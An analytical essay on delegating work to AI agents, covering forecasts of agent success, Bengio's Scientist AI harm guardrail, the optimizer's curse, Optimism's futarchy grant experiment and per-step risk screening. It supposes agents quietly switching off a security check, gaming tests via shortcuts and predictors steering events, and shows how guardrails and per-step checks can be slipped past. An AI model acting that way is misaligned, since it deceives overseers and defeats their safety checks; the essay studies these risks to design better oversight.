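`I` is the set of states in which the action can start. `π` is the policy, which gives the probability of each small step in each state, and `β` gives the probability of stopping in each state. If the action is going to lunch, `I` might include being at work at noon, `π` covers the walk and the meal, and `β` is 1 once the person is back at the desk.

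A planner can do without all three components if it has two summaries, which *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) writes roughly as follows:

`r(s, o) = E[r1 + γ·r2 + … + γ^(k−1)·rk]`

`P(s′ | s, o) = Σ_k γ^k · p(s′, k)`

The first is the expected reward along the way, from the start in state `s` until the action stops after `k` steps. `γ` is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second summary covers the outcome: `p(s′, k)` is the probability of stopping in state `s′` after exactly `k` steps, and the factor `γ^k` discounts outcomes that take longer. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) combines the two into the value of the action, where `V(s′)` is the value of being in the end state:

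`Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, o) · V(s′)`

Suppose an agent costs 1 per day and `γ` is 0.9. With probability 0.8, it finishes in two days and the customer accepts the software, which is worth 10. Otherwise it gives up after four days with nothing. The expected discounted cost is `0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 3.44`, or about 2.2. The discounted weight on acceptance is `0.8 × 0.81`, or 0.648, which adds 6.48 to the value. Delegation is worth about 4.3, and the predictor can calculate this without knowing what the agent will do on any given day.

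An agent that searches is harder to fit into this framework. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a standard extended action involves no further decision-making once it has started, because the program follows its policy until it stops. The designers of a lunch routine know that policy. A delegated agent's policy includes everything the agent will think of, and its next step can depend on all it has learned since it started. The two summaries still make sense, but someone has to estimate them from many runs of the same agent in similar situations. If the agent's maker replaces the underlying model, those runs describe a different policy from the one now in use.

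The summaries also preserve side effects only if the end states include them. In a small simulated world, `s′` can describe everything, but a predictor for a company has to use a much shorter description. If the only end states are "accepted" and "rejected", delivery with the security check on and delivery with it off count as the same outcome, so the summary can be perfectly accurate and contain no information about the harm. Adding "check on" and "check off" to the end states solves this for the security check, but only if someone anticipates that the check might be turned off.

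### How well can anyone predict an agent's success?

Several recent studies have measured how well a predictor can forecast an agent's success before the agent starts. Many use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a predictor that is far too optimistic can still score well.

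In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine work contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and each model could do about half the tasks. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own forecasts, so their poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate forecasts.

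For longer work, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success. They made these estimates either beforehand, when they could read the code but not run it, or afterwards, when they could see the finished work.

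| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's average estimate beforehand was 99%. A chooser that compared this with an accurate 50% estimate for a fixed plan would pick the agent, which succeeds less than a quarter of the time. Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell good work from bad, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Asking several models does not solve the problem, since all three made the same prediction before the work started in 87% of cases and were right in only 13% of those. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and earlier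 Claude models had already shown some improvement from one version to the next.

Predictors that learn from other agents' results do better. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a method from school testing, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

`P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))`

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is higher by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. Ge and colleagues estimate ability from past results and the difficulty of a new task from its features. On new tasks from four collections of programming problems, the best AUROC for each collection was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a forecast based only on the agent's average success rate. On two collections the predictor had not seen, its best scores were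 0.70 and 0.74. The predictor also used information from the correct solution and the tests, which a company would not have before delegating. With only the problem statement, the score on the collection with the best results fell from about 0.84 to 0.79.

Scores like these can overstate how much a predictor knows about individual tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 test collections. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because a predictor can also score well by knowing which agents are strong. They therefore measured how well a predictor ranked tasks within the same collection. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.40 for familiar collections and 0.23 for unfamiliar ones.

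*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) shows that a predictor can score well even if it cannot distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task because it gives all ten attempts the same forecast.

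This isn't much of a drawback for a chooser, because it decides before any attempt begins, and the averaging rule uses the success rate for that agent and that kind of task. Telling a bad run from a good one matters more for someone who can interrupt the work midway. A bigger problem is that the studies mostly measure success by whether the result passes tests. Krsteski and Meyer note that a task may appear easy because it is prone to shortcuts. A predictor trained on such results would forecast success more confidently where agents are more likely to cheat.

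### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The predictor's errors discussed so far have been unintentional. A predictor with a goal of its own could deliberately underrate an agent's dangers in order to recommend it, and Vingean uncertainty would make this hard to detect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called *Scientist AI* that is meant to prevent this. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

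The design first rewrites the training data so that claims and facts have different forms. If a website says that a bridge is safe, the data record only that the website made this claim. The plain statement "the bridge is safe" appears only when it comes from direct measurements, proofs or similar evidence, or when it is a hypothesis whose probability the predictor must estimate. Someone can then ask whether the bridge is safe and get the predictor's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would write.

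Training then pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts, even if their use makes later forecasts more accurate, because the predictor might then learn to make forecasts that steer events. The predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of actions, including the consequences of its own answers. Any agency the system needs belongs in separate code, the *scaffold*, which must select outputs by explicit criteria that people have audited.

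The scaffold includes a *guardrail*. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm `H` is if an action goes ahead, and how likely it is otherwise. The comparison uses log-odds, `logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))`:

`excess(a) = logit P(H | do a) − logit P(H | do nothing)`

If the excess reaches a threshold `α`, the guardrail blocks the action. The word "do" means the forecast includes only what the action would cause. In most of the paper the action is releasing an answer, but the same test can apply to other actions.

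Now let the action be "deploy this agent", and let `H` be the event that somebody switches off the security check. Suppose the chance of `H` is 1% if the company does nothing, and the threshold is 1.

| Action | Chance of harm | Excess log-odds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy the agent | 20% | 3.2 | Withheld |
| Deploy it with instructions to work carefully | 5% | 1.7 | Withheld |
| Deploy it without access to the security settings | 1.5% | 0.4 | Allowed |

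In the middle row, the guardrail blocks delegation with careful instructions because it counts only the harm. In the earlier example, the chooser favored this option over the fixed plan because it was worth 4.85 on average, compared with 4, even with a 5% chance of the shortcut. The guardrail can therefore complement a chooser whose target measure leaves out the harm, provided that somebody has described the harm. `H` can be a broad sentence in ordinary language that doesn't list every way the harm might happen.

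Measuring excess risk in log-odds can also block a small increase in the chance of harm while allowing a much larger one. An action that raises the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 has an excess of 2.3, so the guardrail would withhold it. An action that doubles the chance from 20% to 40% has an excess of 0.98 and would pass. To avoid infinite values, Bengio and colleagues set a minimum probability, and increases below it don't count. Agents with wide access usually add a risk that would otherwise be close to zero, so the rule is strict with them, but it gives less protection to a company whose systems are already in danger.

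### What the guardrail can tell about an agent

The predictor has to arrive at the figure of 20% without being able to foresee the agent's steps. Some of its uncertainty comes from a lack of data, for instance if the agent is new, and the rest comes from a lack of computation. A predictor might have the agent's code and a full description of the company's systems and still not know what the agent's search will find, just as a chess player with a printout of Deep Blue's program would not know its next move.

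Bengio and colleagues allow for limited computation by leaving a safety margin around the threshold. The margin depends on how far the predictor's answer may be from the true posterior. It could be small for a patch whose every line is specified in advance, but shrinking it for an agent that will compare a million plans may require repeating much of the agent's search. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio (2025) says simply that an action should not be taken if the AI isn't sure whether it is harmful. Applied strictly, this rule would probably block most unfamiliar agents with wide access. It would allow agents with long records or little reach, because their side effects can be forecast.

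Doing nothing also has to be safe. If the company's current software is already failing, almost any agent would look harmless compared with doing nothing. This requirement caused trouble for impact penalties too. Bengio and colleagues say that in agentic use the scaffold needs a cautious default action for the comparison.

Coarse options raise a further problem for the paper's main safety result. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers let harm past the guardrail:

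`P(dangerous) ≤ C × R`

`R` is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, and `C` is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that `R` should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, only one in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. They offer the calculation as an illustration and do not rely on independence.

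"Deploy this agent" needs only one approval. By the same rough calculation, one predictor in 100 would wrongly give it, and the agent could then act without further approval. Bengio and colleagues do cover harms that take a single very large error, and a predictor would have to be very wrong to rate an obviously dangerous agent as safe. But when the honest estimate is only slightly above the threshold, a small error is enough to get the agent approved. The argument is therefore stronger when the guardrail checks each of the agent's steps than when it checks only the decision to delegate.

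Bengio and colleagues acknowledge limits to the guarantee. It covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, but not from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The safety result also measures harm by the posterior, which may be wrong about the world. If the data contain no case of an agent copying a customer database, an honest predictor may rate that risk far too low, and the guardrail will let the agent through. In practice, the two quantities in the bound cannot be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues also set requirements for rewriting the data but do not provide a finished method.

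The guarantee also doesn't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, for instance by joining it to a component that makes choices. The safety of such systems is outside the paper's scope, though its rule about audited code would at least make the selection visible. If the scaffold uses an outside agent instead, the audit doesn't cover that agent's search. When asked at the talk how the predictor would fit into a larger system, Bengio replied that it could act as a guardrail for untrusted agents, but that people would also have to design those agents not to exploit its weaknesses.

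## Does picking the highest forecast favour options with more search inside?

Even if a predictor has no goal of its own, its forecasts may lead a company to delegate, because the chooser takes the option with the highest forecast. A delegated option may have the highest forecast because the agent will do better, or because the predictor has overestimated that option more than the others.

### An agent can copy the best fixed plan

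Suppose the menu for the payment software includes a fixed plan `f`, and the agent is free to carry out `f` as well. If the agent picks the plan with the highest expected value on the target measure, then

`E[U | delegate] = max over e ∈ Exec(delegate) of E[U | e] ≥ E[U | f]`

The inequality holds because `f` is one of the plans the agent compares. If the agent finds nothing better, it carries out `f`, and the two options tie.

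Delegation often does better than tie, because the agent decides later, when it knows more. Suppose the software has a fault that is equally likely to be in the database or in the network, and there is a patch for each. Either patch, chosen in advance, has a 50% chance of working. An agent with the same two patches that reads the error log first, then applies the right one, succeeds every time. A fixed plan could also include reading the log, but only if its author had thought of it.

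The same reasoning applies to two versions of one delegation. "Delegate, with access to the security settings" includes every plan available without that access, so its forecast is at least as high. Restricting such an agent can never raise the forecast, so a chooser offered several versions has no reason to prefer a narrower one.

All this assumes that the agent is competent, shares the target measure and costs nothing. Suppose first that the agent is less competent and takes its own estimates at face value. More search then makes the result worse. For example, say the agent knows that the fixed plan is worth 4. It thinks up 20 other plans, each actually worth 2, but its estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. It drops the fixed plan if any of the 20 estimates is above 4, which happens 37% of the time, so delegation is worth about 3.3. If it thinks up 100 plans, it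 drops the fixed plan 90% of the time, and delegation is worth only 2.2.

An agent with other goals may also ignore the fixed plan. A contractor who bills by the hour could prefer a month of work worth 3 to the company over an afternoon of work worth 4. But the goals do not have to match closely for delegation to score higher on the target measure. In the earlier bell-curve model, if the agent ranks its million plans by a goal with a correlation of `ρ` to the target measure, its top plan averages `4.9ρ`. The best of eight fixed plans averages 1.4, so delegation does better on average whenever `ρ` is above about 0.29.

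Costs can also reverse the result. If an agent charges 1 and finds a plan worth 4.5, the company is left with 3.5, which is less than the fixed plan's 4. In the bell-curve model, searching a million plans instead of a thousand costs the company a thousand times as much, but raises the value of the best plan only from about 3.2 to 4.9.

The inequality and the forecast both cover only what the target measure includes. The inequality can hold even when the agent's fee or side effects make delegation a bad choice. In the earlier example, delegation had a forecast of 8.1 but was worth 1.7 to the company.

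### The optimizer's curse

Delegation can also get the highest forecast when it has no advantage. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even when a decision maker's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. This is because an option is more likely to come first if it has been overestimated. The *winner's curse* in auctions is similar, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

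With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's forecast is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, it is too high by about 2. The curse is weaker when some options really are better. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to* the original article, the average disappointment with three options falls to 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. (The article had given 0.22 for the first of these, because of an error in the simulation.)

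A menu can also mix options that are easy to forecast with ones that are hard to forecast. Suppose it has ten options, all truly worth 0. Five are fixed plans, and the predictor's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. The other five are delegated, and the errors about them have a standard deviation of 3. The highest of five draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.16, so the highest forecast averages 1.16 among the fixed plans and 3 × 1.16, or about 3.5, among the delegated options.

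The chooser picks a fixed plan only if all five delegated forecasts are lower than the best fixed one. Each delegated forecast is below 1.16 about 65% of the time, and 0.65⁵ is about 12%. The exact figure is 13%, because the best fixed forecast varies too. So the chooser delegates 87% of the time, and the company gets 0 each time it does.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by almost 20 in either direction. Five of these labels are above 50, the highest being 60, but each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins.

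The curse depends on errors in the forecast, not on uncertainty about the outcome. A bet on a fair coin has a very uncertain outcome, but everyone can forecast its average value exactly, so the curse does not favour it. The same could be true of a delegated project with a well-known 50% chance of success.

Forecasts for delegated options are sometimes less noisy than forecasts for fixed plans. People could forecast a Deep Blue win far more reliably than the result of a fixed list of moves, which would fail as soon as the opponent did something unexpected. With a strong agent and a familiar task, the fixed plan may have the larger forecast errors, and picking the highest forecast then favours the fixed plan. It favours delegation when the agent is new, the task is unusual, or the result depends on what the agent's search finds.

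### Shrinking the noisy forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a *prior*, which is what the company would have expected before seeing the forecast. In the simplest case, where true values and errors both follow bell curves,

`corrected forecast = prior + α × (forecast − prior)`

`α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)`

Here `σ_error` is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors, and `σ_true` is the standard deviation of the options' true values. A noisier forecast makes `α` smaller, which moves the corrected forecast closer to the prior.

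Suppose the company in the ten-option example has a prior of 0 and expects true values to vary with a standard deviation of 1. Then `α` is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the fixed plans and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 for the delegated options.

| | Best of five forecasts, on average | After correction | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plans | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Delegated options | 3.49 | 0.35 | 0 |

A fixed plan now wins about 72% of the time. Both corrected forecasts are still above 0 because the company expected some options to be good, and none on this menu is. If true values did vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking fixed plan would be worth 0.82 on average and the best-looking delegated option 0.37, because less noisy forecasts make it easier to find a good option.

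In the blog post *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal ran 10,000 simulations of a similar choice among 30 charities. The estimates for half of the charities had errors four times as large as those for the other half, though the two groups were equally effective on average. The charity with the highest estimate came from the noisier group 93% of the time, and choosing that group was a mistake in about 70% of the simulations. After the correction, the choice came from the less noisy group 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

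The correction can still favour delegation. A prior of 0 for both kinds of option assumes that delegated projects are no better on average than fixed plans, but the company has reason to expect better from a competent agent that can copy any fixed plan. If similar projects by this agent have averaged 2, a forecast of 3.5 shrinks to 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.15, which easily beats the fixed plans. The decision then depends much more on the agent's record than on the forecast for this project.

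The amount of shrinkage is also uncertain. As titotal points out, it depends on the ratio between the two standard deviations. If delegated projects vary three times as much in true value as fixed plans do, their forecasts can have errors three times as large without needing extra shrinkage. Both standard deviations are hard to estimate because nobody observes true values directly. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for this reason, although it reduces its estimate for deworming programmes to 13% of what the main study found.

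Errors can also be correlated. If all five delegated options name the same agent and the predictor misjudges them all by the same amount, the five forecasts are equivalent to one. A delegated option then wins only 35% of the time instead of 87%, and a correction that assumes independent errors will shrink its forecast too much. However, the predictor will repeat the error on the next menu. A company whose predictor overrates the agent by 3 may keep delegating until somebody compares the results with the forecasts.

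That comparison has to use real results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 articles in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In all but two, the researchers used a predictive model to estimate what their new decisions would have achieved. The paper then simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions where no method could raise employment above the level from random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

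This can happen even if the model is accurate on past data and the researchers use separate data for choosing and evaluating. Many models shrink uncertain estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise. If the amount of shrinkage is wrong, the resulting bias may be small for the decisions people made in the past but large for the unusual decisions an optimiser selects. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating the new method on past cases in which a random assignment happened to match what it would have chosen. One of the refugee research teams has since used this approach to establish real gains.

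The company could do something similar by carrying out a few options at random, which Chen and colleagues' payment rule for decision markets requires anyway. If forecasts are accurate for the random options but too high for the options chosen for their high forecasts, the optimizer's curse is the cause. If they are too high for both groups, the predictor overestimates options in general.

### A second curse inside the option

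A forecast for delegation can be too high even before the chooser compares it with other options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and then somebody picks one of two actions. An analyst who estimates both payoffs in each situation, keeps the higher estimate and averages these over the situations will overestimate the value of the whole tree. A delegated project has this structure, since the agent will see what happens and then decide what to do.

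Suppose both actions are worth 0 in every situation, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two such estimates averages 0.56, so the tree gets a value of about 0.56 instead of 0. Considering more situations does not reduce this bias, because the estimate is too high by the same amount in each. If the project has ten decisions in a row whose payoffs add up, the forecast is too high by 5.6. A plan that fixes all ten decisions in advance has no such bias, unless its author used the same estimates to choose it from several plans.

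The bias grows with the number of plans the agent can choose from. A predictor might rate delegation by estimating 20 plans the agent could use and taking the highest estimate. If all 20 are worth 0, the rating is about 1.9. If the alternatives are five fixed plans that are also worth 0 and have equally accurate forecasts, each of the 25 estimates is equally likely to be the highest. Twenty of them belong to the delegated option, so it is chosen 80% of the time, only because the predictor has had more chances to greatly overestimate it.

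In 2007, Gelman and two co-authors proposed statistical corrections for such trees, partly because working through every branch properly takes a lot of data or computing time. A predictor that starts from the agent's past results avoids the problem, because those results already reflect how well the agent's choices turned out.

### Bets that count only when the news is good

Decision markets have another bias towards uncertain options, caused by the timing of information. The blogger Dynomight illustrated it with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which has a 59% chance of being the case, or always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind B is a day before trading ends. Once trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

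Traders will pay much more than 59 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if coin B lands heads. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and everyone who bet on B gets their money back. Bets on B therefore count only if it is the heads coin. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, traders soon pushed B to 90%, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes.

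In this version the high price does no harm, since traders know the truth about B before the choice. It does harm if the decision may come first. In a second version, the news about B and the end of trading are equally likely to come first. The fair price for B is then

`0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74`

because 0.59 is the chance that B is the heads coin, and the denominator is the chance that the organiser flips B at all. If trading ends before the news, the organiser flips B, although A is slightly better. At this price B would even beat a coin with a 70% chance of heads.

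The same bias could favour delegated options if news about the agent, such as trial results, might arrive between the forecast and the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices mislead but thinks the problem is easy to avoid. He says the decision maker can announce the timing just before deciding, let people with inside information trade, and hold a new market at each possible decision time with "wait" as one of the options. The Manifold article adds that real decisions rarely have odds as exact as those of the coins, or news that arrives on such a fixed schedule.

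### Optimism's grants

In 2025, Optimism, an organisation behind a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, ran an experiment with *futarchy*, Hanson's name for government by decision markets. The coarse options were 22 real projects, and the five with the highest forecasts would each receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's digital token. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots, and they made 5,898 trades.

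The target measure was the increase in a project's *total value locked* (TVL) on the main Superchain networks. TVL is the dollar value of the assets that users have deposited with the project. The organisers compared the average for the week up to 20 March 2025 with the average for the week up to 12 June, 84 days later. Forecasters bought "UP" tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low and "DOWN" tokens if they thought it was too high. They traded with play money, though the best 30 shared a prize of 10,000 OP. Meanwhile, Optimism's Grants Council, a committee that normally awards such grants, ranked the same projects.

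| Project | Forecast increase in TVL | Council's rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Below 10 |

The five forecasts add up to about $239 million. The actual increase was about $31 million, according to a participant who replied to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Rocket Pool, which had the highest forecast, stayed at $0. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer of all the projects that it or the council selected. Its five choices together still grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Most of this difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point.

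The optimizer's curse probably explains only a small part of the total error, although a winning forecast of $59 million followed by a result of zero looks like an example of it. The forecasts were too high for all the projects, including those that did not win. The five winners had an average forecast of $47.8 million, and the next five averaged $39 million. Even if the whole difference came from lucky errors, it would account for only about $9 million of the roughly $42 million shortfall per winner.

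The organisers suggest several other causes. Forecasters who traded with play money lost nothing by being too optimistic. Every project's forecast also started at $50 million, which may have anchored later forecasts. And some people may have traded to influence the grants rather than to forecast accurately. In the discussion under *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, participants complained that teams could easily organise votes for their own projects. One forecaster, who had started with 100 play tokens, decided against a trade after realising it would change the top five.

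These options were coarse because the projects were independent teams and each option's description named only the team and the size of the grant. Traders had little information about the teams' plans when trading began. The same forecaster felt as if they were "betting on the entire project" instead of judging what it would do with the grant, and thought this helped well-known projects that needed the money least.

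The council faced a similar problem. The participant who counted the $31 million had also voted in the council's ranking, and described receiving little more than "names on a spreadsheet". They left some of their voting slots blank as a result. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic of the experiment objected that the council normally judges how applicants will use a grant, but here had to guess like a trader. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

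Plans might have revealed the problem with Rocket Pool. The project wanted to increase use of its token on the Superchain, but the measure counted deposits with Rocket Pool itself. If the project had worked only on the token, even complete success would have scored $0. The council seems to have missed this too, since it ranked Rocket Pool second.

The forecasts also mixed the effect of the grant with everything a team would have done anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* used the near tie for fifth place to separate the two. Polynomial came fifth and received a grant, while Silo came sixth with a nearly identical forecast and received none from the market. If projects on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike, a later difference between them is probably due to the money. The grants at first seemed to increase TVL, but the effect was no longer statistically significant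 after the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth.

Such a small experiment provides little evidence about whether markets or committees choose better. The market and the council disagreed about only three of their five choices, and one outlier determined the result of the comparison. Much of the change in TVL may also reflect currency prices. According to the critic in the guidance thread, Balancer & Beets lost value when measured in ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The experiment also cannot show whether picking the highest forecast favours delegation, because none of the options was a fixed plan.

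A later pilot had a very different result. In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation offered $100,000 to one of four lending projects. Geer (2025) reports that each team published how much TVL it expected with and without the grant, and that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000. The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest gap between its forecasts with and without funding. Morpho's average TVL over the following 30 days was $207 million, 11.8% more than expected. One winner is too few to establish that the curse was absent, and the pilot differed from Optimism's experiment in several ways, including its shorter period. Morpho could have looked for a new way to use the grant, but it distributed the money in the same proportions as in its most recent rewards campaign.

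## Are finer-grained options easier to keep safe?

A company that distrusts forecasts for whole projects could fill its menu with single steps, such as "open the configuration file", "change line 40" and "run test 12", instead of "delegate the project to an agent". The chooser picks a step, a simple program carries it out, and the chooser then gets a new menu.

Small steps have safety advantages. A person can read each one in seconds, the predictor only has to forecast what one command will do to one system, and the executor has nothing left to search through. A harmful shortcut also has to appear on the menu before anyone can take it. An agent in charge of the whole project might switch off the security check without mentioning it, but a menu of single steps would have to include "switch off the security check", and whoever writes the menu can remove it. If something looks wrong after step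 12, the company can stop before step 13.

But these advantages apply to one step at a time, and a finished project may take hundreds.

### The search moves to the chooser

Suppose the system has 50 *primitive actions*, the smallest steps it can take, and the project takes 20 of them in a row. The number of possible plans is

`50^20 ≈ 10^34`

Twenty menus of 50 options in a row allow about 10^34 plans. A computer that examined a billion plans a second would need about 300 quadrillion years to get through them. Each menu gives the chooser at most 5.6 bits of selection, but all 20 together give up to 113 bits. The agent that compared a million plans had only 20 bits. Most of the 10^34 plans are useless, as most random series of commands are, so the total shows how much room there is for search rather than how hard anyone searches.

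How much of that room the chooser can use depends on what the forecasts cover. If they cover only the immediate effect of a step, the chooser cannot plan. Opening the configuration file does not by itself bring the customer any closer to accepting the software, so it rates no higher than doing nothing. If the forecasts cover the final result, the rating of the first step depends on the 19 steps after it, and the same chooser will pick those:

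`rating(a1) = E[ max over a2 of E[ max over a3 of … ] ]`

Each "max" stands for a later choice, and each `E` averages over what the system might learn before that choice. The innermost term is the forecast of the target measure once all 20 steps are settled. To rate the first step, the predictor therefore has to predict what the chooser will do at every later step, which is the planning the agent used to do. The company's own predictor and chooser together now form an agent that replaces the outside one.

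The exchange removes the executor with goals of its own and lets the company record every forecast and step. But the whole search now relies on the predictor's estimates, which brings back the optimizer's curse. If all 50 actions are equally good and the errors in rating them have a standard deviation of 1, the highest rating at each step is too high by about 2.25 on average. Over 20 steps whose payoffs add up, the forecast for the plan is too high by about 45 on average. For a plan picked at random, the forecast error would have a standard deviation of only about 4.5.

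Removing dangerous steps also helps less than one might expect. Removing one action out of 50 eliminates about a third of the plans and leaves about 6 × 10^33. Some of those may still switch off the security check through steps that aren't explicitly about security, such as copying the configuration file, editing a line of the copy and restarting the software with it.

### Small risks add up

The company could also have the predictor screen each step for harm. Suppose it blocks any step with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a project consists of 200 steps that each carry a chance of 0.1%. Every step passes with plenty to spare. If the risks are independent, the chance of harm somewhere in the project is

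`1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%`

The same 1% limit would have blocked the project if the company had applied it to the project as a whole. The harm guardrail, which compares an action with doing nothing, can also approve every step of a plan it would block as a whole if it checks the steps one by one.

Assuming the steps fail independently is convenient, but the actual risk may be lower or higher. If all the steps would go wrong together, perhaps because the system has mistaken the live server for the test server, the total risk could be as low as 0.1%. If no two steps can go wrong in the same project, the total risk is 20%.

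A stricter limit on each step would solve the problem in theory. To keep the risk of a 200-step project below 1%, each step may carry a risk of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. But to be 95% confident of a figure that low, the company would need a record of about 60,000 harmless steps. That is equivalent to 300 harmless projects, which would be enough to establish the 1% figure directly, so dividing the work into smaller steps doesn't reduce the amount of evidence the company needs.

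It could instead keep a running total of the forecast risks and stop when the total reaches 1%, which would happen after ten steps. The total is never lower than the true risk if each forecast is right and accounts for everything that has happened so far. But forecasts this small are hard to get right. If a predictor puts each step's risk at 0.004% when it is really 0.1%, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the total stays below 1% for all 200 steps and none of them are stopped.

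Taking earlier steps into account matters because some harms come from a combination of steps. Copying the customer database to a test server may be routine, and so may giving a contractor access to that server, but doing both gives the contractor access to customer data. Checking the second step alone would not reveal this problem.

### Judging whole sequences

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, bases a proposal for regulators on this problem, out of concern about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Developers decide which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out anything dangerous in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances, and a combination of a few is probably harmless too. Osogami argues that nobody can presume that thousands or millions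 of actions chosen by an optimiser are harmless, because they may gradually bring about a state in which a normally safe action is no longer safe.

Osogami proposes judging an agent's sequence of actions alone, and requiring that the sequence be safe from any starting state that normally occurs. Ideally, a regulator would judge each action together with the state of the world at that moment, but Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophic risks because nobody can observe the full state or list the features that would give warning. Actions are easier to observe because the agent can record them.

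The simplest version of the proposal limits how many actions an agent may take in a row without consulting a person. The agent may take `T` actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of `T − 1` actions carry very low risk. If it has not finished after `T` actions, it must stop or consult a person. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may run without a person, and what evidence they have that shorter runs are safe. The reasoning is similar to that behind existing rules about computing power, under which a model trained with somewhat more computation than earlier, harmless models is presumably also acceptable.

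The step from `T − 1` to `T` rests on the assumptions that the shorter sequence ends in a safe state and that no single action can cause a catastrophe from there. Osogami says that both assumptions need support from experience and that they fail for some sets of actions. They are more plausible for extinction than for everyday harm, since one command can delete a company's only copy of a database.

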